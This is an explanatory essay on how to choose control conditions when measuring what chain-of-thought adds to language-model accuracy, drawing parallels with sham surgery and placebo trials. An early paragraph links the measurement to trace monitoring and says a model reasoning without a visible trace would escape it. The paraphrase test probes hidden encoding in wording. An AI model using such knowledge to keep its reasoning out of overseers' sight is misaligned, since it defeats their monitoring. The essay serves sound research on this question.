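# Choosing a control condition for measuring what chain-of-thought contributes

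## What a reasoning trace contains and how its contribution was first measured

Large language models answer many difficult questions more accurately if they first write out some working. This working, which comes between the question and the final answer, is the reasoning trace, also called chain-of-thought. Researchers estimate how much the trace contributes by measuring the difference in accuracy between a normal run and a control condition, a second run in which they remove the trace, cut it short or replace it with something else.

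This number matters partly because developers read traces to understand a model's motives and to catch dangerous plans. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers 43 benchmarks, points out that a model able to reason at length without a trace would largely escape this monitoring.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of prompting a model. One example asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. When the prompt included a sample question with only its answer, the model replied 27. When the prompt also included the working for the sample question, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, Google's PaLM model with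 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) solved 17.9% of the problems without a reasoning trace and 56.9% with one.

The 39-point gap reflects more than the value of reasoning, because the two runs also differ in other ways. Its size depends a good deal on how the experimenter builds the run without a trace. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured one commercial model against two such runs. The trace added 2.7 points when they only asked for a direct answer in the control condition, and 16.0 points when they began the answer themselves and cut it off after a few words. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, the model was free to write out its working in the control run. Any reasoning it writes there is residual reasoning, which makes the trace look less useful than it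 is.

### How a model writes a trace

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Generation is autoregressive: the model takes in the whole sequence so far, produces one token, appends it, and starts again with the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)),

where S(0) is the user's input, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". They compare the process to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add a single word between resets. Whatever this person wants to keep has to go on the board. Models do store some internal results from earlier steps to save time, but the store contains nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens.

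Early experimenters had to prompt a model for a trace, either with worked examples or with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Developers now train reasoning models to write one without such prompts. These models write the trace in a thinking block, a marked part of the output that ends with a special end-of-thinking token, and then give the answer.

Since the model's only input is the sequence of tokens, an experimenter can write the beginning of its output, called a prefill, and let the model continue from there. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) interrupted a reasoning model after each sentence of its trace by appending "Therefore, the final answer is" and an opening bracket, and the model filled in an answer. Placing this kind of prefill directly after the question gives an answer-only condition, in which no visible reasoning precedes the answer.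 The sequence doesn't record who wrote each token, but the model may still be continuing a text that it would rarely have begun on its own.

### Three things a trace supplies

The most obvious contribution is a set of intermediate results that the model can read back. One of the problems Bogdan and colleagues studied asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits gives 20, and the model's trace started towards that answer. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The model worked in stages, each using numbers it had written down earlier. It converted 66666 to decimal, wrote down 419,430, and worked out the binary length from that figure. It then identified the conflict with 20 and checked both calculations.

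Some evidence from inside models suggests that they compute the values in a trace around the point where they write them. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a variable's value from a model's internal activity, on multi-step arithmetic. The probes became accurate a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. The content of a trace also seems to matter more as problems get longer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems became much less accurate relative to models trained on correct traces as the number of operations grew.

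A trace also gives the model more token positions in which to compute. A model does a limited amount of work for each token it produces, and every token already in the sequence adds slightly to what it can do at the next step. Levy and colleagues stress that this increment is fixed regardless of the token's content, so even a row of dots could, in principle, help a little. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) treats useful content and additional computation as the two competing explanations of why traces work.

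That pairing leaves out the format. A trace is a familiar kind of text that leads into an answer, and models respond to its form as well as its steps. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) reports a case where worked examples with invalid reasoning still led the model to a correct answer. Garcia (2026) provides more direct evidence in *The Last Word Often Wins*, which tested models on correct reasoning that ended in a wrong line of the form "The answer is X". In models from five families at about 7 billion parameters, that line could override all the steps before it, and accuracy dropped to zero or nearly zero. A model with 32 billion parameters followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time, so the effect may be weak in the largest models.

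Deleting the trace disturbs all of this at once. The intermediate results are gone, the model has fewer positions to work in, and it must begin its answer at a point where it may seldom have begun one in training. The last change can produce strange scores. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 judged whether texts were positive or negative. It scored 79% with a trace and 3% when asked for only the one-word answer. Guessing would score roughly 50% if the two labels were about equally common. The researchers rule out output format as the cause because stricter format instructions did not help, and they conclude that the model cannot function without its steps. That conclusion seems premature, because a model that lacked only reasoning should still be able to guess. A score so far below chance suggests that the model often failed to return a usable answer at all.

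*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes separating the components by comparing a direct answer with four alternatives: the model's own trace, a correct trace supplied by the experimenter, a slightly corrupted trace, and an irrelevant text of the same length. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) report a similar experiment on an image generator that writes a plan before it draws. They object that "score with reasoning minus score without" mixes the effects of the extra tokens, the knowledge the plan recalls and the composition it specifies. They kept the generator and its random seeds fixed and changed only the plan. On a scale from 0 to 2, the system's own plan of about 131 words raised the score by 0.40, while empty prose of similar length changed it by −0.05. One 30-word sentence from an unrelated language model did about as well as the system's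 own plan. Their objection to the subtraction also applies to language models, but the figures do not carry over to a language model working through arithmetic, because an image generator uses its plan as a description of the picture.

### The first ablations

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested three possible causes of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. They showed the model a few worked examples before each question, eight for most of the arithmetic problems, and varied what the examples contained. In the first variant, only an equation came before the answer. The second used a row of dots, one for each character in the equation, to give the model room to compute without any content. Dots used this way are called filler tokens because they have no bearing on the question. The third variant put the full reasoning after the answer, too late to influence it. If the examples merely helped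 the model recall relevant knowledge, this variant should have worked too.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tasks. MAWPS is a collection of mostly easier word problems. The coin task asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone, and SayCan asks for a sequence of robot actions that fulfils a request. The SayCan figures come from PaLM, and the rest come from LaMDA, an older 137-billion-parameter Google model that took fewer resources to query.

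| Worked examples contain | GSM8K | MAWPS | Coin flip | SayCan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 49.0 | 80.8 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 99.6 | 91.7 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 50.7 | 74.2 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 | 50.2 | 83.3 |

On GSM8K, none of the substitutes recovered any of the gain. One problem shows why the equation fell short. Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping pong game and 25% more in the second 20 minutes. Prompted for an equation, LaMDA confused the minutes with the points, wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, and answered 6. With a full trace, it found 5 points for the second period and 9 in all. A trace's prose contributes less when the equation is easier to read off the question. On such questions, the equation alone recovered nearly half of the gain on MAWPS and more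 than three quarters on SVAMP, another set of word problems.

Wei and colleagues concluded from the dots that additional computation alone does not explain the gain. That is probably right for these models, but the test was weaker than it looks. The dots matched the length of an equation, which has far fewer characters than a written solution, so they gave the model less room for computation than a trace would have. Baseline accuracy on GSM8K was also only 6.5%, so even a harmful control could not have lowered it much. On SayCan, where the baseline was 80.8%, accuracy fell by 6.6 points with the dots. That is about eight of the set's 120 questions, too few to support a strong conclusion. Still, accuracy should not have changed if the dots were just an empty substitute for reasoning.

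### Four tests on one model

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) focused instead on faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning reflects the process that produces the answer. A trace might be post-hoc, written after the answer is already settled. It might also mask computation that the text does not mention, or carry information in its choice of words that a human reader would miss. The paper introduced tests for each possibility, and later researchers have reused them to measure what a trace contributes.

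Lanham and colleagues used a 175-billion-parameter assistant that had been tuned on human feedback. They chose eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 traces for every question, with a prompt that ended in "Let's think step by step". After the model had written its reasoning, they asked it for the single most likely answer, started the answer sentence themselves, and recorded the probability of each option as the next token. The traces were short by present standards, averaging four sentences, compared with 144 for those that Bogdan and colleagues later collected from a reasoning model on hard mathematics.

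The truncation test cut each trace after every sentence in turn, from keeping none of the trace to keeping all of it, and measured how often the model gave the same answer as it did with the whole trace. The result was summarised as the area over the curve of this rate plotted against the share of the trace kept. An area of 0 would mean that cutting never changed an answer. A larger area means that the answers depended more on later sentences.

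In the **added mistakes** test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain an error, and the first model continued from there. The second model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find what percentage of the population have at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. The second model changed 24% to 20%, and the first model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

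| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Area, truncation | Area, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions, 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
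| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks that ranked lowest. Lanham and colleagues were surprised by how loosely these areas followed the gain in accuracy. LogiQA has the second-largest area but gained only about one point. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell almost five points with a trace, but its answers depended on the trace as much as MMLU's did. A trace can evidently change many answers without improving accuracy.

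On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after a trace more often than one with 175 billion. The experimenters also tested addition problems, varying the difficulty by changing how many numbers there were to add. Traces changed the answer less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. A plausible explanation is that a capable model already knows the answer to an easy question. On such questions, reasoning will show little measurable contribution, whatever control is used.

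In the paraphrasing test, Lanham and colleagues used a language model that had not seen the question to reword the opening sentences of each trace. The original model then continued from the new wording. The end of the trace was not reworded because the last sentences usually state the answer, and a paraphrase would still give it to the model. Accuracy stayed close to that of the original traces on almost all tasks, so the benefit does not seem to come from information encoded in the exact wording.

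**Filler.** Finally, Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole trace with tokens made of a space and three dots, in lengths from zero up to the longest of the 100 traces for that question. The dots could now be as long as the reasoning they replaced, which fixed one weakness of the 2022 test. Accuracy did not rise on any task, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA as the dots became longer. They say this may be because such a sequence lies outside the model's training distribution.

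They make the remark in passing, to explain a small drop on two tasks, but it also affects how to interpret the other six. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in an experiment and those a model was trained on or would produce itself, and a shift cost is the accuracy lost because of that difference. Suppose that the extra positions raised accuracy on some task by three points and that the strangeness of several dozen dots lowered it by three. Accuracy would not change, so the experiment could not distinguish this case from one in which the positions had no effect. Later experiments with newer models did find gains from meaningless tokens.

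The plain comparison has the same difficulty. When Lanham and colleagues removed every sentence of a trace, the prompt still invited the model to think step by step, then immediately asked for the most likely answer "given all of the above". If the 28% on AQuA comes from that run, as their account suggests, some of the 15-point gap between it and the 43% may reflect the odd prompt rather than the missing algebra.

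## What sham surgery and active placebos show about choosing a control

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A patient who goes without an operation also misses the anaesthetic, the night in hospital and the surgeon's attention. Researchers have therefore tried a range of controls, some of which take away much more than others.

### What each control holds constant

Many patients get better regardless of treatment. Some illnesses pass on their own, and people tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are worst, so their next measurement is usually better (regression to the mean). An untreated group changes for these same reasons, but its members don't get the attention or hope that come with treatment. People on a waiting list also go untreated during the trial, but they are promised treatment later.

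An inert placebo, such as a sugar pill, gives the control group the routine of taking a medicine and the belief that it may help. That belief is equal in the two groups only while patients are blinded to which group they are in. Side effects can reveal the real drug, so an active placebo contains a substance that imitates them. In surgical trials, the control is a sham operation, in which the surgeon copies everything except the part thought to work. Researchers can also give both groups most of the real treatment and leave one component out of the control. The comparison then doesn't measure any benefit from the shared part.

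*Arthroscopic subacromial decompression for subacromial shoulder pain (CSAW)* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2018) compared decompression with two of these controls. Decompression is keyhole surgery that removes tissue to make room for the shoulder tendons. One control group had only the arthroscopy, in which the surgeon looks into the joint through a thin camera and removes nothing. The other had no treatment beyond a single appointment with a specialist. NEJM Journal Watch reports average scores after six months of 32.7 for decompression, 34.2 for arthroscopy alone and 29.4 for no treatment, on a scale where higher is better.

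Surgery was therefore 3.3 points ahead of one control and 1.5 points behind the other. Removing tissue seems to have added nothing, and whatever produced the 3.3 points was also present in the arthroscopy group. It might have been the patients' belief that they had had an operation, the care around it, or the arthroscopy itself. The Finnish trial *Subacromial decompression versus diagnostic arthroscopy for shoulder impingement* also found no worthwhile advantage for decompression over arthroscopy after two years.

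### Sham operations on knees and hearts

Moseley, O'Malley and colleagues (2002), in *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee*, tested two forms of a operation that American surgeons were performing more than 650,000 times a year. In lavage, the surgeon flushes the joint with at least ten litres of fluid. In débridement, the surgeon also shaves rough cartilage and trims torn tissue. About half of the patients in earlier, uncontrolled studies had reported less pain. Moseley and colleagues randomly assigned 59 patients to débridement, 61 to lavage and 60 to sham surgery.

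For the sham, the surgeon made three one-centimetre cuts in the skin but put no instrument into the joint. The surgeon still asked for all the instruments, moved the knee as if operating, and splashed salt water to imitate the sound of lavage. The patient stayed in the operating room for as long as a débridement takes, then spent the night in the hospital, where the nurses did not know which procedure the patient had received.

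Two years later, average pain on a scale from 0 to 100 was 51.6 after the sham, 53.7 after lavage and 51.4 after débridement. Moseley and colleagues put the smallest difference a patient would notice at 13.5 points. Judging by the spread of the scores, the difference between débridement and the sham has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way, so a noticeable benefit is very unlikely.

The sham differed from the real surgery in its anaesthesia. Patients who had real surgery received a general anaesthetic and a breathing tube, while the sham patients received a tranquilliser and an opioid and breathed for themselves. Most of the sham patients apparently could not tell. Two weeks after the procedure, 13.8% of them guessed that they had had a sham, compared with 13.2% of those who had real surgery. A visible flaw in a control may do no damage if the subjects don't react to it, but the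 researchers had to ask the patients to find out.

According to *Developing a placebo-controlled trial in surgery*, several critics also questioned whether results from one surgeon at one hospital would hold elsewhere. The trial also had no untreated group, so natural fluctuation in the disease could have produced the improvement seen in all the groups. That improvement therefore doesn't prove a strong placebo effect, though people often cite the trial as proof of one.

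Moseley and colleagues describe an earlier trial of lavage with a different weakness. Its control group also had lavage, but with 250 ml of fluid instead of the treatment group's three litres. Both groups reported better function, and the main outcome showed no significant difference between them. If 250 ml is enough to help, such a trial will find no effect even if the treatment works. Residual reasoning in a run that is supposed to have no trace makes a null result ambiguous in the same way.

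*Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)*, published in 2017, tested a procedure that widens a narrowed heart artery, usually with a small tube called a stent, to relieve angina (chest pain on exertion). Doctors had often seen symptoms improve after the procedure, but no blinded trial had compared it with a sham for this purpose. The researchers spent six weeks adjusting each patient's medication, then randomly assigned 105 people to the real procedure and 95 to a sham. Six weeks later, treadmill time had risen by 28 seconds in the treated group and 12 seconds in the sham group, as NEJM Journal Watch reports. The difference was 16.6 seconds (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 42.0).

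In the sham group, the wire that measures pressure inside the artery caused four complications, which doctors had to treat with the real procedure. The analysis still counted these patients as controls. This is standard practice and preserves the random assignment, but it slightly dilutes the comparison.

In *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy for a degenerative meniscus tear*, Finnish surgeons examined every patient's knee through an arthroscope before assigning the patient, during the same operation, to have the torn tissue removed or to have sham surgery. The two groups therefore had the same treatment until assignment. An experimenter can do something similar with a language model by letting it write part of a trace and then starting both conditions from that part.

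### Whether a trial could have found an effect

A trial has assay sensitivity if it could have detected a treatment effect, had there been one. Without it, a result of "no difference" provides little evidence about the treatment. Moseley and colleagues planned for this by recruiting enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting a moderate effect. In 72 of 84 comparisons, their confidence intervals excluded the smallest difference that would matter to a patient.

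ORBITA's result is harder to interpret. Its patients had just had six weeks of careful drug treatment, which left less angina for a stent to relieve. *Angina e Ensaio ORBITA 2*, a Brazilian commentary, adds that almost a quarter of them had no ischaemia, the shortage of blood to the heart muscle that stenting is meant to correct. Treadmill times did not clearly differ between the groups, but results on a stress ultrasound of the heart improved slightly more in the treated group, so stenting had a physical effect.

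The same research programme ran a second trial, ORBITA-2, with 301 patients who had confirmed ischaemia and took little or no medication for angina. *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina* (2023) reports that the odds of being free of angina after 12 weeks were more than three times as high after the real procedure as after the sham. The researchers attribute the difference between the two trials' results to the fact that ORBITA measured what the procedure adds to good medication, while ORBITA-2 measured what it does largely by itself.

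Studies of reasoning traces have the same problem when the questions are so easy that the model hardly needs a trace, or so hard that even a harmful control can barely lower its score. Drug researchers sometimes guard against this by adding a third group that takes a medicine already known to work. If that medicine doesn't beat the placebo either, the trial couldn't detect much. A study of a language model could similarly add a condition in which the experimenter supplies a correct solution. If that doesn't raise accuracy on a set of questions, a null result for the model's own trace on those questions is very weak evidence that the trace doesn't help.

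### Controls that do harm

A control can make its subjects worse, which makes the treatment look better than it is. Psychotherapy researchers suspect that waiting lists have this "nocebo" effect, the harmful counterpart of a placebo effect. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (2014) combined 49 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, with 2,730 participants. It used network meta-analysis, which can compare two controls that never appeared in the same trial if researchers have tested both against a common third condition.

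Although neither group had any therapy, people who received no treatment had 2.9 times the odds of improving that people on a waiting list had (confidence interval 1.3 to 5.7). But the difference disappeared when the researchers tried to adjust for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results, and they had too few high-quality trials to check it on those alone.

*Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials* (Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the analysis with 123 studies and 12,596 people. The odds ratio for improvement with no treatment, compared with a waiting list, shrank to 1.93 (interval 1.30 to 2.86). If 20% of people on a waiting list improved, that ratio would mean about 33% improved with no treatment. Against the waiting list, the ratio was 2.03 for a psychological placebo and 2.66 for a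 placebo pill. The comparison is partly indirect, so differences between the people who joined each kind of trial may explain some of the gap. Even so, the larger analysis makes it hard to dismiss the original finding as chance.

The promise of treatment is probably part of the mechanism. *The Other Side of the Coin* describes suggestions that people on a waiting list expect not to improve, and that they give up their own ways of coping because effective treatment is on its way. Asking a model to think step by step and then requiring an immediate answer is somewhat similar. The model might have answered a plain question better. The gain that Ariel and colleagues measured for one model also depended heavily on the control, although residual reasoning may explain part of that dependence.

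Placebos can also be suspect. The REDUCE-IT trial compared icosapent ethyl, a purified omega-3 fatty acid, with a mineral oil placebo in people already taking statins to lower their cholesterol. Over a median of 4.9 years, 17.2% of the treated group and 22.0% of the placebo group had a heart attack, a stroke or another event the trial counted, according to *Global eligibility and cost effectiveness of icosapent ethyl*. Another large trial, STRENGTH, compared omega-3 fatty acids with corn oil, and its results contradicted those of REDUCE-IT.

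Several measurements got worse in the people who took mineral oil. *Unraveling the discrepancies between REDUCE-IT and STRENGTH trials with omega-3 fatty acids* reports that their median C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, rose from 2.1 to 2.8 mg per litre. Their LDL cholesterol rose by 10.5%, according to a European food safety review, *Update of the risk assessment of mineral oil hydrocarbons in food*. One proposed explanation is that the oil interferes with the absorption of statins.

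Defenders of the trial reply that these changes were too small to matter. *Do patients benefit from omega-3 fatty acids?* compares the C-reactive protein figures with those of another trial, whose patients started at 4.3 mg per litre. *A Practical Approach to the Management of Residual Cardiovascular Risk* cites an analysis that found no link between the changes and the patients' later heart problems, and points to JELIS, an earlier trial that supported the treatment and did not use mineral oil. The European review also reports mixed results from other trials in people with heart disease or diabetes. LDL cholesterol rose less in six of them than in the two largest, and in two it fell or stayed the same. The US drug regulator concluded that mineral oil was unlikely to explain the whole benefit and approved the drug.

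That conclusion leaves open how much of the benefit it does explain. The measured difference is the drug's benefit plus any harm from the placebo:

measured difference = benefit of treatment + harm of control.

REDUCE-IT found a cardiovascular event rate 4.8 percentage points lower in the drug group than in the placebo group. If mineral oil had raised the placebo group's rate from 20% to 22%, for example, 2 of those points would come from the oil's harm and 2.8 from the drug's benefit. The trial can't separate the two effects because it had no group that took neither. Accuracy that a model loses to distribution shift in the control condition inflates the apparent value of a reasoning trace in the same way.

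### Active placebos

Tricyclic antidepressants have noticeable side effects, so a patient who develops a dry mouth may conclude that they are taking the drug and not the placebo. *Active placebos versus antidepressants for depression* (Moncrieff, Wessely and Hardy, 2009), a review that Cochrane first published in 2004, pooled nine trials in which the placebo contained atropine, a drug that mimics some of these effects. The trials dated from 1961 to 1984 and had 751 participants.

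The antidepressants improved mood by 0.39 standard deviations more than the active placebos did. One trial from 1961 raised this figure. Only 9% of its placebo patients had improved after eight weeks, and its raters may have known which patients were taking the drug. Without that trial, the difference fell to 0.17, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.34. At 0.17, the average patient on the drug does better than about 57% of patients on the placebo. Most earlier reviews had found larger effects, up to 0.81 for one type of depression. Moncrieff and colleagues suggested that these effects were inflated because patients and raters were not kept blind when the placebo was an ordinary one.

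The argument depends on comparing different sets of trials, with different patients and different ways of measuring mood. Atropine might also relieve depression, which would make the antidepressants look weaker than they are, but Moncrieff and colleagues cited a randomised trial that did not support this. Atropine also did not guarantee blinding. In one of the nine trials, both raters saw more improvement in patients they guessed were on the antidepressant.

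A stronger test gives an active placebo to some people and an ordinary one to others within the same trial. Cochrane's *Do treatment effects in randomised trials differ when using active placebo* (2023) found 21 such trials, with 1,462 participants. If belief improves the results people report, those on the active placebo should do better. They did better by only 0.08 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.20 better to 0.04 worse. But in the five trials with the lowest risk of bias, the advantage was 0.24, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.34. These five were not typical clinical trials, so the result may not apply to ordinary patients.

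*Impact of active placebo controls on estimated drug effects in randomized trials* (Laursen, Broager and colleagues, 2025) again made comparisons between trials, but on a much larger scale. It gathered 123 meta-analyses that each included trials with both active and ordinary placebos, 1,698 trials in all, and used 727 of them for the main result. Drugs looked about 2% more effective, measured as an odds ratio, when the control was an ordinary placebo. The data were compatible with a range from a 23% exaggeration to a 24% underestimate. For a single new topic, the plausible range was about threefold in either direction.

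This newer evidence gives no reason to discount every trial that used an ordinary placebo. But it is too imprecise to rule out the concern that Moncrieff and colleagues raised about antidepressant trials, and the five best-run trials favour that concern. A researcher has to ask whether the subjects in a given trial could tell the treatment from the control, and whether noticing the difference would change the outcome.

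An active placebo may also imitate the wrong features of a treatment. Some trials of the psychedelic drug psilocybin have used niacin, a vitamin that makes the skin flush and tingle but doesn't alter perception. *Psychedelic-Assisted Therapies for Psychosocial Symptoms in Cancer* reports that participants and therapists in some trials correctly guessed which treatment had been given more than 90% of the time. Two studies of computerised brain training used lessons in software such as Microsoft Excel as what they called an active placebo. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* objects that people may not expect a spreadsheet course to improve their scores on cognitive tests, and that nobody had measured their expectations. Text that matches a reasoning trace in length and grammar could fail in the same way if the model treats it as an obviously different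 kind of document.

### What people are told and what they get

A standard drug trial estimates the drug's effect as the response to the drug minus the response to the placebo. This assumes that the drug helps just as much whether or not the patient expects it to. The balanced placebo design tests that assumption by telling some people they will get the drug and others that they won't, then giving it to only some of each group.

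*Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects* (Lund, Vase and colleagues, 2014) used the design with 48 healthy volunteers. The researchers caused pain by injecting strong salt water into a jaw muscle, with or without the anaesthetic lidocaine, and told the volunteers either truthfully or falsely whether they were getting lidocaine. Each volunteer went through all four conditions in random order. The main hypothesis was that lidocaine and the belief that one had received it would together relieve less pain than the sum of their separate effects.

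The invented pain scores below show why that would matter.

| | Told "no drug" | Told "drug" |
|---|---|---|
| Receives no drug | 60 | 45 |
| Receives drug | 40 | 35 |

The drug lowers pain by 20 points in people who don't believe they are getting it and by 10 in people who do. Belief alone lowers pain by 15 points. Together, the drug and the belief lower it by 25 points, less than the 35-point sum of their separate effects, perhaps because little pain is left to remove. A trial in which everyone believes they are getting the drug would measure a drug effect of 10 points, half the effect it has without the belief.

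How much a reasoning trace contributes may also depend on the text around it. An experimenter could test this with four runs, with and without the trace, and in each case with and without a sentence stating that the reasoning is complete. If the trace adds 20 points without the sentence and 10 with it, no single number describes its contribution, and two of the four runs would not be enough to show this.

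### Counterparts for reasoning traces

The table pairs each medical control with the closest equivalent in an experiment on a language model.

| Medical control | What it holds constant | What still differs | Counterpart for a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Natural course of the illness, regression to the mean | Attention, belief and the treatment itself | A plain request for the answer alone |
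| Waiting list | The same, with treatment promised for later | The same, plus any effect of waiting | An invitation to reason, then an immediate demand for the answer |
| Inert placebo | Routine of treatment, and belief while blinding lasts | Side effects and the drug's intended action | Filler tokens, as many as the trace had |
| Active placebo | Some of the side effects as well | Intended action, plus any unwanted action of the substitute | Fluent text of similar length that does not solve the problem |
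| Sham procedure | Setting, cuts, time and aftercare | The step thought to work | A thinking block that opens and closes as usual, with no working inside |
| One component removed | The rest of the treatment | That component | The model's own trace with certain steps deleted or altered |

Some of these parallels are loose. Moseley and colleagues kept their sham patients in the operating room for as long as a real débridement would take, whereas an empty thinking block ends immediately. A patient's belief in the treatment also has no clear equivalent in a model. Filler dots might help a model just by adding computation, so the size of placebo effects in patients can't be used to predict the size of filler effects in models. And because a reasoning model has been trained extensively to write traces before it answers, removing the trace may be closer to stopping a medicine that someone has relied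 on for years than to withholding a new one.

The experimenter has an easier job than the doctor, because a model can be tested under one condition and then another without being changed by the first test or remembering it. After a sham knee operation, a patient would go into the real one with a knee that had already been cut and a memory of the first operation. Most trials therefore compare different people, who vary a great deal. Pain scores within each of Moseley's groups had a standard deviation of about 23 points. Some drug trials give each patient every treatment in turn, which requires fewer patients, but an earlier treatment can affect the response to a later one, and patients can compare the treatments. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials* describes a trial of this type that used the sedative lorazepam as an active placebo for morphine, and about two thirds of the participants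 still guessed their treatment correctly.

A language model with fixed parameters carries nothing over between runs that each start from a fresh input, so the experimenter can use the same questions in every condition. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in each condition and gets 150 right with a trace and 130 without, a gain of 10 percentage points. If the two conditions used different questions, the standard error of that gain would be about 4.6 points. If they used the same questions, and the model got 30 right only with the trace and 10 right only without it, the standard error would fall to about 3.1 points, because the 160 questions with the same result in both runs would no longer add noise.

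Doctors have to ask patients which treatment they think they had, and the answers are only a rough guide to what the patients noticed. A researcher with access to a model's token probabilities can measure a control's unfamiliarity directly, by calculating how improbable each token of the control text is under the model and comparing the result with that for the model's own traces. If the control text is less probable, its unfamiliarity may be lowering the model's accuracy, but the comparison doesn't show how many correct answers were lost.

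## Deciding which effect to measure

"How much does reasoning contribute?" can mean several things, and a control that suits one meaning may mislead on another. Epidemiologists have a similar problem with treatments that come in several versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding". Some mothers stop within three months and others add bottles, so the phrase doesn't define one treatment with one effect on a baby's weight. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* warns that a study that overlooks such differences will produce unstable estimates. "No reasoning" is similarly ambiguous because an experimenter can ask for the answer alone, close the thinking block early or fill it with dots, and the same model may score differently under each condition.

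### Five effects

Let Y(t) be a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions when the text t appears between the question and the answer. Y(own) is its accuracy with its own chain of thought, and Y(none) is its accuracy with no text in between. Each effect is a difference between two values of Y.

The **total effect** of letting the model reason is Y(own) − Y(none), which matters to someone who wants to know what a model can do without a readable trace. The **effect of content** is Y(own) − Y(sham), where the sham is text of the same length that contains no work on the question. The **effect of extra positions** is Y(filler) − Y(none), so the filler run is the treatment and the empty run is the control. The **effect of exact wording** is Y(own) − Y(paraphrase), where the paraphrase keeps every step but changes the wording.

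The **effect of one step** is Y(own) − Y(own without that step). It depends on whether the model can keep reasoning after the edit. If the model has to answer immediately, the difference measures how much the finished trace loses without the step. If it can keep reasoning, it may work the step out again. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that inserting random text or characters often made models' traces more than 50% longer, not counting the insertion. Unchanged accuracy after an edit may therefore mean the model repaired the damage.

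A step may also matter because it states the answer. Garcia gave a 3-billion-parameter model worked solutions to GSM8K problems and corrupted the last third of each. Accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line giving the answer, but by only 4 when Garcia removed that line first. Most of the apparent value of the last steps came from the stated answer.

One can also ask what a piece of reasoning is worth compared with the same amount of new reasoning. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut traces after t tokens, let the model continue for B more, and compared its success rate with that of fresh attempts given the same total:

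advantage(t) = success when continuing from t − success when restarting with t + B tokens.

The study tested two small models on 89 mathematics problems, giving 178 combinations of model and problem. Only one combination showed a large advantage for the partial trace that a restart with 4,096 tokens did not remove. But when budgets were exactly matched, continuing a long partial trace beat restarting in all nine comparisons, by a median of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger restart budgets usually reached the same success threshold, so the partial traces mostly saved tokens, though a comparison with no reasoning at all might have made them look indispensable.

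### Splitting the total effect

Adding and subtracting Y(sham) divides the total effect into two parts:

Y(own) − Y(none) = [Y(own) − Y(sham)] + [Y(sham) − Y(none)].

The equation holds for any sham text, because Y(sham) cancels out, so it doesn't show that the first bracket measures the effect of the content and the second the effect of the extra tokens. Suppose a model scores 80% with its own trace and 60% with none. If it scores 58% with dots, content appears to contribute 22 points and extra tokens −2. If it scores 66% with irrelevant prose of the same length, the figures become 14 and 6, which also add up to 20.

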